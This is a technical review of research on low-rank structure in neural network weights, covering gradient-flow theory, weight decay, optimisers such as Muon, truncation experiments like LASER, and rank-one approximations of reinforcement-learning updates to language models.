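For ordinary initial weights, D is large. A 1,000-by-1,000 layer whose random entries have variance 1/1,000 starts with an energy of about 1,000, and nearly all of it counts towards D. Its σ1 starts at about 2 and must reach about 95 before the bound guarantees an energy share of 90%. Training is unlikely to raise σ1 that far. If the inputs have length one and the widest margin is 0.1, a loss of one millionth requires the product of the layers to have a strength of about 140. Four equally strong, aligned layers reach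 this when each has a σ1 of about 3.4.

Ji and Telgarsky do not cover networks with several outputs, but the mechanism suggests that with c outputs, the layers can share up to c nonzero singular values, because the last layer has c rows. For example, a linear network that has to copy two independent inputs to two outputs needs two equally strong components.

They also trained AlexNet, a nonlinear network, with ten outputs on CIFAR-10. In its last three layers, the ratio of the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm was much larger than the minimum for matrices of those shapes. That minimum is a weak baseline because a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix already has twice the minimum ratio.

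### Two-layer networks on nearly perpendicular inputs

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) analyses two-layer networks of such neurons, again with one output and two classes. Only the first layer is trained. The second layer's weights are fixed and equal in size, positive for some neurons and negative for others. The training inputs must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the squared length of the shortest is much larger than the number of examples times the largest dot product between two different inputs.

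Under gradient flow, the first-layer matrix converges in direction to a matrix of rank at most two. In the limit, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with coefficients that depend on which inputs the neuron responds to positively. All the positive neurons respond positively to one class and negatively to the other, so they have the same weight vector, and the negative neurons share another.

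A rank-two matrix is not necessarily close to rank one. Suppose the inputs are exactly perpendicular and equally long, with equal numbers of examples in each class and of neurons of each sign. Let P and N be the sums of the inputs in the two classes. The positive neurons are proportional to P − γN and the negative ones to N − γP, which gives a gap ratio of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1, the ratio is only 1.22 and the energy share is 60%.

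Even so, the rank-one truncation assigns every input to the same class as the original. The sign of the network's output depends only on the input's projection onto P − N, which the leading component preserves up to scale. The truncation reduces the outputs on the training inputs to 60% of their original size. A rank-one approximation can therefore preserve a network's classifications even when the leading component has a low share of the energy.

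The trained network separates the classes with a linear boundary even if the true rule is nonlinear. Frei and colleagues give an example with four clusters of inputs, labelled so that every linear boundary misclassifies half of all new examples. With enough input dimensions, the network fits its training data but still learns a linear boundary.

Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* that, under ordinary gradient descent, the stable ranks of the positive neurons' weights and the negative neurons' weights each tend to 1. The two groups can point in different directions, so the whole matrix can have rank two. The bound on the distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

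With ordinary ReLU neurons, Kou and colleagues prove only that each group's stable rank stays below a constant. For exactly perpendicular inputs, it converges to about 2, for roughly the following reason. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, and learning from one input does not change its response to a perpendicular one. Each positive neuron therefore accumulates only the positive-class inputs that activated it at the start, which are a random half of the class. The neurons' coefficients on these inputs form a matrix in which half the entries are zero and the rest are the same positive number. Setting every entry to the average gives a rank-one matrix with half the energy, and the other half is spread over many weak components, so the stable rank is about 2.

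With 1,000 such neurons and 1,000 positive examples, the gap ratio is about 16. The rank-one truncation gives about the same total output as the original on each training input, but all of the neurons respond at half strength instead of half of them responding at full strength.

The scale of the initial weights also matters. For a smoothed leaky ReLU and small enough initial weights, Frei and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant that doesn't depend on the network's size. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a setting that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With the default initial weights, the stable rank never fell below 74.0 in a million steps, compared with about 258 for a random matrix of the same shape. With initial weights 50 times smaller, the stable rank fell to 3.25. Accuracy was essentially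 the same in both cases, so one cannot infer the spectrum from a network's accuracy.

### What one gradient step adds

A single training step can also add a rank-one component to random weights. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies the first step on the first layer of a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, squared error and Gaussian inputs. In its analysis, the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion.

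The gradient is a sum over training examples. Each example contributes its input vector times the output error, and each neuron scales this by its second-layer weight and the slope of its activation function. At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is essentially the label. The slopes have the same average for every neuron, and deviations from that average largely cancel in the sum. The gradient is therefore close to a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the second-layer weights and the label-weighted sum of the inputs, up to a constant factor. With n examples, the relative error of this approximation in the spectral norm shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

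After the step, the weights are a random matrix plus a planted component. If the step is large enough to pass the visibility threshold described earlier, one singular value leaves the bulk and the others stay where they were. The new component's read direction aligns with the linear part of the function that generated the labels, but the amount of data limits how closely. For a noiseless linear target, the squared dot product between the two directions cannot exceed 0.5 with as many examples as input dimensions, or 0.8 with four times as many.

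Even a clearly visible component can hold little of the energy. If a step adds a component of strength 10 to a 4,096-by-4,096 random matrix, scaled so that the edge is at 2, the gap ratio rises to about 5, but the component holds only 2.4% of the energy. To hold about half, it needs a strength of 64, the square root of the width. Ba and colleagues analyse both scales. They find that after any fixed number of the smaller steps on the first layer, retraining the second layer cannot beat the best linear model. For certain targets, retraining it after a single larger step can beat that model.

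In real data, inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, gave the inputs one dominant direction q and found that two rank-one components often describe the gradient better than one. The first reads the error-weighted sum of the inputs, as before. The second reads q, whether or not q helps to predict the labels. The standard deviation along q is n^ν for n examples, compared with at most 1 in the other directions, and the exponent ν determines which component dominates:

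| Exponent ν | Standard deviation along q if n = 750 | Approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Below 5 | Rank one, reads the error-weighted sum of the inputs |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 5 to 27 | Rank two, reads both |
| Above 1/2 | Above 27 | Rank one, reads q |

These results hold in the limit of large networks, under further technical conditions, so the numbers are only a rough guide. In the first row, the error-weighted sum can itself point mostly along q if the errors correlate strongly with it. Compared with smooth activation functions, ReLU also weakens the first component relative to the second.

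Output scaling affects what the first component reflects. If the network divides the sum over its m neurons by m, the output starts near zero and the errors are essentially the labels. If it divides by √m, the random initial outputs are large enough to also contribute to the errors. A dominant component in an early weight update may therefore reflect the labels, the strongest direction in the data, or partly the random starting point.

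### Why weight decay favours low-rank products

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This penalizes the squared singular values of a single matrix, but for a product of two matrices, such as a query-key matrix, it effectively penalizes the singular values of the product.

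Let M = AᵀB, where A holds the query weights and B the key weights. Many pairs of factors give the same M, so the question is which pair costs least. Write the SVD of M as UΣVᵀ. Then

Σσᵢ = trace(UᵀAᵀBV) ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

in Frobenius norms. The first inequality holds because the trace is the dot product of the entries of AU and BV. The pair A = Σ^½Uᵀ and B = Σ^½Vᵀ makes both inequalities exact. The smallest possible penalty for a given M is therefore λ times the sum of its singular values, which is called the nuclear norm.

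Suppose the rest of the loss is half the squared distance between M and a target matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1, and let λ = 2. Decaying M directly divides each singular value by 3, so the gap ratio stays at 3.3. Decaying the factors subtracts 2 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which leaves 8, 1 and 0 and raises the gap ratio to 8. In general, when the factors are decayed, a component remains only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than λ per unit increase in its singular value from zero. Weight decay should therefore lower the rank of query-key matrices, but it produces rank one only if a single component meets this condition.

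The argument assumes that A and B factor M with the smallest possible sum of squared entries, and weight decay drives them toward such a factorization. Under gradient flow without decay, AAᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant, as in deep linear networks. With decay, it shrinks as e^(−2λt), and the sum of squared entries is smallest for a given M when this difference is zero.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) explains why the effect appears early in training. In the paper's experiments, weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both the query-key and the value-output products, even when the model never saw the same example twice. The paper also found that low rank in these products can harm language models, and that setting weight decay separately for attention layers has advantages.

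The usual amount of weight decay may be too small to have much effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured the rank of the two products during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Stronger decay lowered their rank, but the default setting left them near full rank.

### Weight decay and clustered data

Weight decay can also lower the rank of a single matrix if the data fall into a few tight clusters. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Rank Collapse*, start from the fact that when training has converged, the pull of weight decay on a matrix W exactly balances the gradient of the loss:

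λW = −∇L

W therefore has the same rank as the gradient. Each example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, the outer product of an error vector and an input vector. If the data contain only K distinct pairs of input and label, the gradient has rank at most K, and so does W.

The hidden vectors of examples in the same class often become more alike in later layers. Zangrando and colleagues show that this clustering can bring W close to rank K, an effect they call neural rank collapse. The distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most a constant times the within-cluster variation, divided by λ. The variation can be measured at any earlier layer, so W can be close to rank K if the examples form tight clusters at any of them.

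In a classifier with ten well-separated classes, this predicts a rank of about ten, not one. The "constant" also depends on the trained weights and can be large. Finally, the bound limits the absolute distance, but stronger weight decay shrinks W itself, so even a small distance could be large relative to W.

### Spectra measured during training

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked the singular values of four practical networks: a VGG image classifier, a UNet image generator, an LSTM speech recogniser and a transformer language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of nearly all the matrices fell during training. (Their measure is the entropy of the scaled singular values divided by the ordinary rank, so its values aren't comparable with the entropy effective rank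 used here.)

Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further. The coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.1 for VGG and from 0 to 10 for the other models, and with too much decay, the weights collapsed towards zero. The rank fell similarly in a small transformer as it began to generalise.

However, the alignment between layers did not match the theory. The singular vectors of adjacent layers started out unaligned, and those of the strongest components became only weakly aligned. Heavy weight decay made the alignment much tighter in the transformer but not in the other networks. The low rank may therefore have a different cause than in deep linear networks.

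The rank also depends on the labels. Yunis and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 until it made no training errors, and its inner layers had a much lower rank with the true labels than with random ones. With random labels, the images in a class share no structure, so the network has to fit them more individually.

### Which assumptions fail in language models

A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token, so the single-output argument does not limit its layers to rank one. The same text can also continue in different ways, so the loss cannot reach zero and training does not drive the weights to grow without limit. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, that growth made the other components negligible.

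Language models are far from meeting the condition that inputs be nearly perpendicular. For Gaussian inputs, Frei and colleagues require the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would need on the order of a million dimensions. Language models have a few thousand dimensions and train on billions of tokens or more. A nearly rank-one first step also does not imply a nearly rank-one final matrix, because later steps can add components that read and write other directions.

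The bound for clustered data also becomes uninformative with 50,000 different next tokens, because even one tight cluster per token would allow a rank far above the width of the matrices. Language model training also usually stops before the loss and the weight decay balance.

The nuclear-norm argument applies only if the loss depends on the query and key weights solely through their product. With rotary position embedding, the loss also depends on the query-key matrices for other distances between tokens, so finding the factors with the smallest sum of squares becomes a different problem. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, also does not simply minimise the loss plus a sum of squared weights, because it rescales the gradient of each weight but not the weight decay.

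The theorems also don't cover the head that finds the largest number, since it has a softmax and 64 outputs. The task more likely explains its high gap ratio, because a single component is enough to rank the numbers.

### Optimisers that flatten the spectrum

Muon, a newer optimiser, directly counteracts the growth of a dominant component. It keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and replaces all the nonzero singular values of that average with approximately the same number. In the exact version, every singular component receives the same coefficient (*Spectral Allocation*, 2026), so if the average gradient of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has full rank and an energy share of 99%, the update has an energy share of 0.1%.

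Muon with weight decay also limits σ1. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and adds an update whose singular values are all η, then σ1 cannot exceed 1/λ if it starts below that value. Several components can approach this limit together, whereas under ordinary gradient descent the strongest can keep growing relative to the others. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), the singular values of the trained query, key and value matrices of a LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters showed signs of regularisation with Muon but not with AdamW. The paper attributes this to an implicit nuclear-norm constraint, which would favour few components, but a limit on σ1 constrains the spectral norm and has no such preference.

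The difference between optimisers also depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In a small image classifier of matched architecture and training budget, AdamW did not collapse the rank, and it outperformed Muon.

A matrix's initial values can determine whether its rank rises or falls during training. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) examined output projections initialised to zero, which therefore start at rank zero. Under AdamW, their rank kept rising until training ended. The paper also tested a version of Muon that equalises only the largest singular values of the update. This kept the weight spectra stable and gave most of Muon's structural benefit, although equalising the smaller singular values also helped.

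## What is lost when a trained network's smaller singular values are removed?

Little in training pushes a language model's matrices toward rank one, so a rank-one approximation drops components that may be useful. Researchers can test whether they are useful by deleting them and running the network. In one set of experiments, deleting the components with the smallest singular values hurt performance more than deleting components with larger ones. In another, deleting most of a matrix's components nearly doubled a model's accuracy on factual questions.

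### Where trained spectra depart from the random baseline

Staats and colleagues, who compared BERT, Pythia and Llama with the Marchenko-Pastur law, found that the departures depend on the type of matrix. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has an MLP, which processes every token's vector separately. The MLP's up-projection maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, and its down-projection maps the neurons back to the residual stream. Llama also has a gate matrix, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection. In layer 10, the singular values fell outside the random range as follows:

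| Matrix | Pythia (410 million parameters) | Llama (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Above | Above |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
| Attention output | Neither | Neither |
| MLP up-projection (and gate) | Above and below | Above and below |
| MLP down-projection | Above and below | None below |

BERT's up-projection in the same layer also had outliers at both ends. The weak outliers, like the strong ones, aligned with directions of variation in the layer's inputs.

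The pattern changes with depth. Pythia's value matrix has many more large outliers in layer 20 than in layer 2. In layer 15, the strongest components of Pythia's attention-output matrix align with the inputs, but the weakest components of its down-projection matrix do not.

The strongest and weakest singular components also develop at different times. After 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, the strongest components of every matrix type in layer 10 were already aligned with the inputs, though the attention-output matrix later lost this alignment. The weakest components of the MLP matrices became aligned only late in training.

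### How a weak component can matter

Whether a singular value counts as small depends on the shape of the matrix. In a random square matrix, the singular values go down to zero, so the weakest components contribute almost nothing. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the usual shape of an up-projection, the largest singular value is only three times the smallest. The weakest tenth of the components holds 3.3% of the energy in this taller matrix, compared with 0.08% in a square one. If a trained up-projection has a singular value below the random range for its shape, this therefore suggests that training shrank that component relative to the others.

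Shrinking a component can be useful because it reduces how much one input direction counts relative to the rest. Suppose the inputs' standard deviation is ten times as large along one direction as along any other, and the matrix has a singular value of 0.3 for that direction and 1 for the others. That direction then contributes three times as much to the output as any other, so removing it causes nine times as much squared error. The data-weighted SVD would rank it first.

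Alignment alone does not show that a weak component matters in this way. Staats and colleagues measured how well a singular vector matched whichever direction of variation in the inputs was closest to it, even if the inputs hardly vary along that direction. A weak component aligned with such a direction would contribute almost nothing.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) divides the singular vectors of a language model's embedding and unembedding matrices into bands by singular value, and uses these bands to filter the model's internal vectors. It found that the band with the smallest singular values carries the signals responsible for attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention without contributing much content. A direction with a small singular value in the unembedding matrix has little direct effect on the next-token scores, but later attention heads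 can still use it.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

To measure how much each part of the spectrum matters, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much perplexity rose on BookCorpus.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity considerably for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did progressively less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle, so the size of a singular value is a poor guide to its importance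 in those matrices.

In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2025, Staats and colleagues again compare the outliers with the bulk. They report that removing the singular values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing those inside it. They also propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how weak components can carry more information than stronger ones.

These results support keeping the strongest components, but not keeping only the single strongest one. Pythia's matrices have 1,024 singular values, so the largest tenth is about 100 components.

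### Before and after fine-tuning

The smallest singular values became more important in a second experiment. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and removed one tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning had no clear effect on final accuracy, which stayed within the variation between five training runs. Removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning caused a sharp drop in accuracy. According to the published version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced the model to near-random guessing.

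Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small singular values, but their experiment does not quite establish this. When they removed components before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning could repair the damage by restoring the missing directions or finding another way to do the task. The model had no chance to recover when they removed components afterwards, so the smallest components may have been equally important at both times. A better test would be to reset the smallest components of the fine-tuned model to their values before fine-tuning instead of deleting them. If accuracy fell as sharply as it did with deletion, the changes that fine-tuning made to those components would be responsible.

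Removing the smallest singular values after fine-tuning is the relevant test of faithfulness because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The result shows that the fine-tuned model uses the components with those values, whether or not fine-tuning added anything new to them.

### Truncation that raises accuracy

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated matrices of trained language models without retraining them. The basic form of their method, LASER, truncates a single matrix. They tried different matrices, layers and ranks, chose the combination with the best accuracy on 20% of a dataset, and tested it on the remaining 80%.

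The model studied most closely was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions on topics such as a person's mother tongue, truncating MLP matrices made the model worse in early layers but better from about layer 20 onwards, especially when the truncated matrix was the up-projection. Attention matrices tolerated heavy truncation but gained little from it.

The best truncations were extreme, at times removing 99% of a matrix's components. In GPT-J, this leaves about 40 components out of 4,096. Accuracy before and after truncation, in percent, was as follows on five of the datasets:

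| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

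Across eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task. Truncating several layers of GPT-J at once raised its accuracy on CounterFact to 29.2%.

Most of the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation concerned facts that appear rarely in its training data. Before truncation, the model often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components instead, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the strong and weak components push the output towards different answers, and that this conflict produces a common word.

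### Why the more accurate model is less faithful

A truncated model is faithful in behaviour only if it also reproduces the original's wrong answers. On CounterFact, the truncated GPT-J was right 24.0% of the time and the original 13.1%, so their answers differed on at least 10.9% of the questions. On the gender task, they differed on at least 26.6%.

Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is "French". The strong components of a matrix give "French" a score of 5 and "the" a score of 4, while the weak components add 2 to "the" and nothing to "French". The original network therefore answers "the", while the truncated network answers "French". Studying the truncated network could show that the matrix contains the fact and how the network retrieves it. But it could not explain why the original network answers "the", because the weak components cause that answer.

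LASER selects truncations that raise accuracy, which a truncated model can do only by answering differently from the original. *Compress to Impress* (2025) presents LASER as a way to adapt a model without gradient-based training, which is a better description than approximation.

Truncation can worsen other measures of performance. Truncating an up-projection raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating a down-projection instead raised it to 4.9. In six of the 24 combinations of model and task, accuracy improved but the loss on the task rose, meaning the model gave the correct answers a lower probability on average.

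A direct test of faithfulness is to compare the original and low-rank models' answers question by question, or their probabilities for every possible next token. Equal perplexity does not prove faithfulness, because two models can predict text equally well while making different mistakes.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Staats and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of fine-tuning and truncation. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT before truncating it and found that the small singular values were important. Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so under this explanation the components with small singular values did not yet contain anything the tasks required.

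Staats and colleagues also suggest that the weak components may store the effects of alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Alignment can lower a model's performance on some tasks, so removing those components might raise its scores on those tasks while undoing the alignment. They tested this on BERT's answers to yes-or-no questions, not on an aligned model, so it remains a conjecture.

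The order of the steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the weakest components of Pythia's MLP matrices mattered without any fine-tuning. The experiments also differ in which layers were truncated. Hsu and colleagues truncated all twelve layers of BERT, and Staats and colleagues removed components from every layer at once, whereas LASER's largest gains came from truncating carefully chosen late layers.

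Much of the conflict between these results comes from comparing different measures. Removing components raised perplexity in both Pythia and GPT-J. Only accuracy on particular tasks improved, and accuracy can rise even when a model departs from its original behaviour.

### Truncating what a network learned about arithmetic

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, claims that even components with little energy can be essential to a learned algorithm. This is a single-author preprint on very small transformers, with between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters. (It is dated February 2025 but cites preprints from February 2026, so the year is probably a slip.)

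Xu trained the transformers to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). The networks showed grokking, which means they fitted the training examples early but learned to answer new ones correctly much later and rather suddenly. All of them ended with an average accuracy of about 98% or more.

For each weight matrix, Xu then subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, truncated the difference, and added it back to the initial weights. The truncation covered every matrix in the transformer layers at once, but left the token embeddings and the output layers in their final state. A second method, described below, used the main directions of the training path. The average accuracy over three network sizes was:

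| Weight decay | 64 components of each matrix's change | Five directions of the training path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 98% |

Accuracy for individual networks ranges from 3% to 87%, with a mean of 43%. The preprint's summary instead reports a mean of about 1% for 64 components, which is no better than guessing among 97 answers. The summary describes truncating each weight matrix, so its figure may come from a harsher test that also truncated the embeddings and output layers. The output layers alone cannot explain the gap, because truncating only them to rank 64 left accuracy above 99%. The individual results are the better guide to the effect of truncating the transformer layers.

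Xu also reports that accuracy was still at chance with 50 components, which held about 88% of the energy. This percentage looks slightly too high. In the 128-dimensional networks, reaching 90% of the energy took about half the components, or 64, and reaching 99% took about 80% of them. Since the singular values decrease, the first 50 could then hold at most about 87%. If the 88% refers to the Frobenius norm instead of its square, the energy share is 77%, which fits the other numbers better.

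A more serious problem is that weight decay almost entirely erases a matrix's initial weights, and the change in the matrix includes this loss. With a weight decay of 0.1 and Xu's learning rate of 0.001, each training step multiplies the weights by 0.9999 before adding the new update. The smallest network needed about 157,000 steps to generalise, enough to shrink its initial weights by a factor of several million. The change is therefore approximately the final matrix minus a complete random matrix.

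Suppose the final weight matrix has rank one. The change from the random initial matrix still has full rank, because it has to cancel that matrix. If the change is truncated, it cancels only part of the initial matrix, and the rest remains as noise. Truncating the final matrix itself to rank one would be exact.

This would also explain why truncation did more harm at higher weight decay. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller final weights, so the same leftover noise is larger relative to them. The spectra also fit. A random square matrix needs 51% of its components to capture 90% of its energy, and one twice as wide as it is tall needs 66%. Xu's weight changes, which come from matrices of both shapes, needed between 44% and 52% on average, so they were only slightly more concentrated than random matrices. Truncating the final weights instead of the changes would show how much of the failure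 comes from the leftover noise.

The second method treats all the weights at a given moment of training as one long vector. Xu found the main directions in which this vector moved and projected the total change onto the first few. Three directions recovered 57% to 99% accuracy in individual networks, and five recovered 94% to 99%. Xu concludes that what the network learned is low-rank as a path through training but full-rank in each matrix, so anyone interpreting the network one matrix at a time will miss it.

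Each direction of the training path specifies a change to every entry of every matrix, so a path with few directions can still end at full-rank matrices. For example, if a network's weights move in a straight line from zero to a random matrix, the path has only one direction, yet the final matrix has full rank. The path also ends at the final weights, so its main directions should come close to reproducing them. Having few directions means that training followed a simple path, but the resulting computation may still be complex. Storing five directions takes five times as many numbers as storing the weights themselves.

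### What energy share predicts about function

If the inputs to a matrix are spread evenly in all directions and the kept components have an energy share of s, the root-mean-square error in the output is √(1 − s) times the root-mean-square output. The error is therefore 10% of the root-mean-square output for an energy share of 99%, 32% for 90% and 35% for 88%. A network can be expected to fail when the output of every matrix is typically off by about a third.

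The energy share is also a poor guide to whether the truncated network still works. In Xu's smallest network, 64 components held about 90% of the energy of the changes at every level of weight decay, but accuracy after truncation was 67% at the lowest level and 3.5% at the highest. In the largest network, 64 components were only a quarter of the total and held less than 90% of the energy, yet accuracy at the lowest weight decay was 74%. Energy counts the cancelled initial weights and the learned weights equally, although only the learned weights perform the arithmetic.

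A matrix without learned structure can be just as important to the network. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then removed components from the first two layers of each network until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one did no better than random guessing. Its later layers had learned to use the outputs of the random matrices, so the network needed those matrices even though their spectra matched the random baseline.

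The loss gradient can be used to separate functions that the singular values do not. Xu identified the ten directions in weight space to which his arithmetic networks' addition loss was most sensitive, and removed them from the final weights. Accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks stayed within 1% of its original level.

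## Are the weight changes made by fine-tuning effectively rank one?

To learn what fine-tuning added to a network, interpretability researchers usually decompose the weight update rather than the final weight matrix. Two groups examined the updates that reinforcement learning makes to language models and reached conclusions that look incompatible. One found that the leading component of each update reproduces nearly all of the improvement in reasoning, while the other found that the updates have almost full rank.

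In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers from another source.

### One component recovers the reasoning gains

Cai, Cao and colleagues (*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, 2025) studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. Each had been trained on mathematical reasoning with one of five reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO), all of which could change every weight. The team computed the SVD of each matrix's update, kept only the leading component, scaled it up to the norm of the whole update, and added it to the original model.

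They tested the resulting models on six benchmarks, most of them mathematical. On average, the rank-one models recovered 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. After learning the card game Kuhn poker by self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 65% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its rank-one version won 62%.

The main measure, relative accuracy, is the rank-one model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, so it includes what the model could already do before training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 73.9% to 88.5%. The model therefore had a relative accuracy of about 84% before reinforcement learning, and a rank-one model with a relative accuracy of 99% achieves 94% of the gain, which is still striking for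 one component per matrix.

### The updates have almost full rank

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. They included methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as zero. For four models, they also computed the rank of each matrix's update. The average rank was 99.8% of the maximum for Tulu 8B (trained with DPO), 99.5% for Eurus 7B (PRIME), 99.4% for DeepSeek Math 7B (GRPO) and 99.2% for Llama-3 8B (KTO).

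Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, also gives average ranks above 99% for Tulu and Eurus. This is not independent confirmation, because Mukherjee and colleagues had already measured both models, and Balashov's preprint closely repeats their other findings and misnames some of the algorithms (calling GRPO "Gated PPO").

These ranks do not contradict Cai and colleagues, because numerical rank counts every singular value above a tiny threshold. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.001 has full rank, even though the largest accounts for more than 99.99% of the energy. A sparse matrix can also have full rank. If only the diagonal entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix are nonzero, 99.98% of its entries are zero and it still has full rank. A sparse matrix can have rank one only if its nonzero entries fill every intersection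 of some set of rows with some set of columns.

Rounding alone could produce both the sparsity and the high rank. The released models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with seven bits of precision after the leading one. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than half that is rounded away. Whether a change is rounded away depends on the size of the weight, which varies irregularly across a matrix. An update that was exactly rank one before rounding would therefore usually be sparse and nearly full rank afterwards.

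*The Path Not Taken* (2025) allowed for this uneven spacing when it counted unchanged weights. It still found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. A fixed threshold therefore does not explain the contrast. But some of the unchanged weights may have received changes too small to store.

### What the enlarged component tests

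The factor by which Cai and colleagues enlarge the leading component is

α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ1 = √(stable rank)

where ΔW is the weight update and the norm is the Frobenius norm. (They call it an L2 norm, which for matrices often means the spectral norm, but the factor would then always be 1.) If the stable rank is 25, the leading component holds 4% of the energy and the test multiplies it by 5.

Their own measurements are close to this example. In models trained with DAPO, the leading component has on average 19.3% of the norm of the whole update, which implies an energy share of about 3.7%, a stable rank of about 27 and an enlargement of about 5.2. The leading component stands out, since in a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix it would have only 3.1% of the norm. But the update is far from rank one, because truncating it to one component discards about 96% of its energy.

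Suppose the improvement is proportional to the size of the leading component, which is plausible for small enough updates. If that component multiplied by five produces the whole improvement, then at its actual size it produces a fifth. The other four fifths must have come from the rest of the update, which the test leaves out. The experiment therefore shows that moving far enough in one direction is sufficient for the improvement, but not that training achieved it that way.

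Accuracy cannot keep growing in proportion to the leading component's strength, so the component's true share may be larger than a fifth. Cai and colleagues enlarged the component by different amounts and found that performance rose rapidly and then levelled off, with a peak at about 0.7 times the matched norm. For a typical DAPO update, that is still about 3.6 times the component's actual strength. Without enlargement, the component would be at about 0.19 times the matched norm, probably where performance is still rising.

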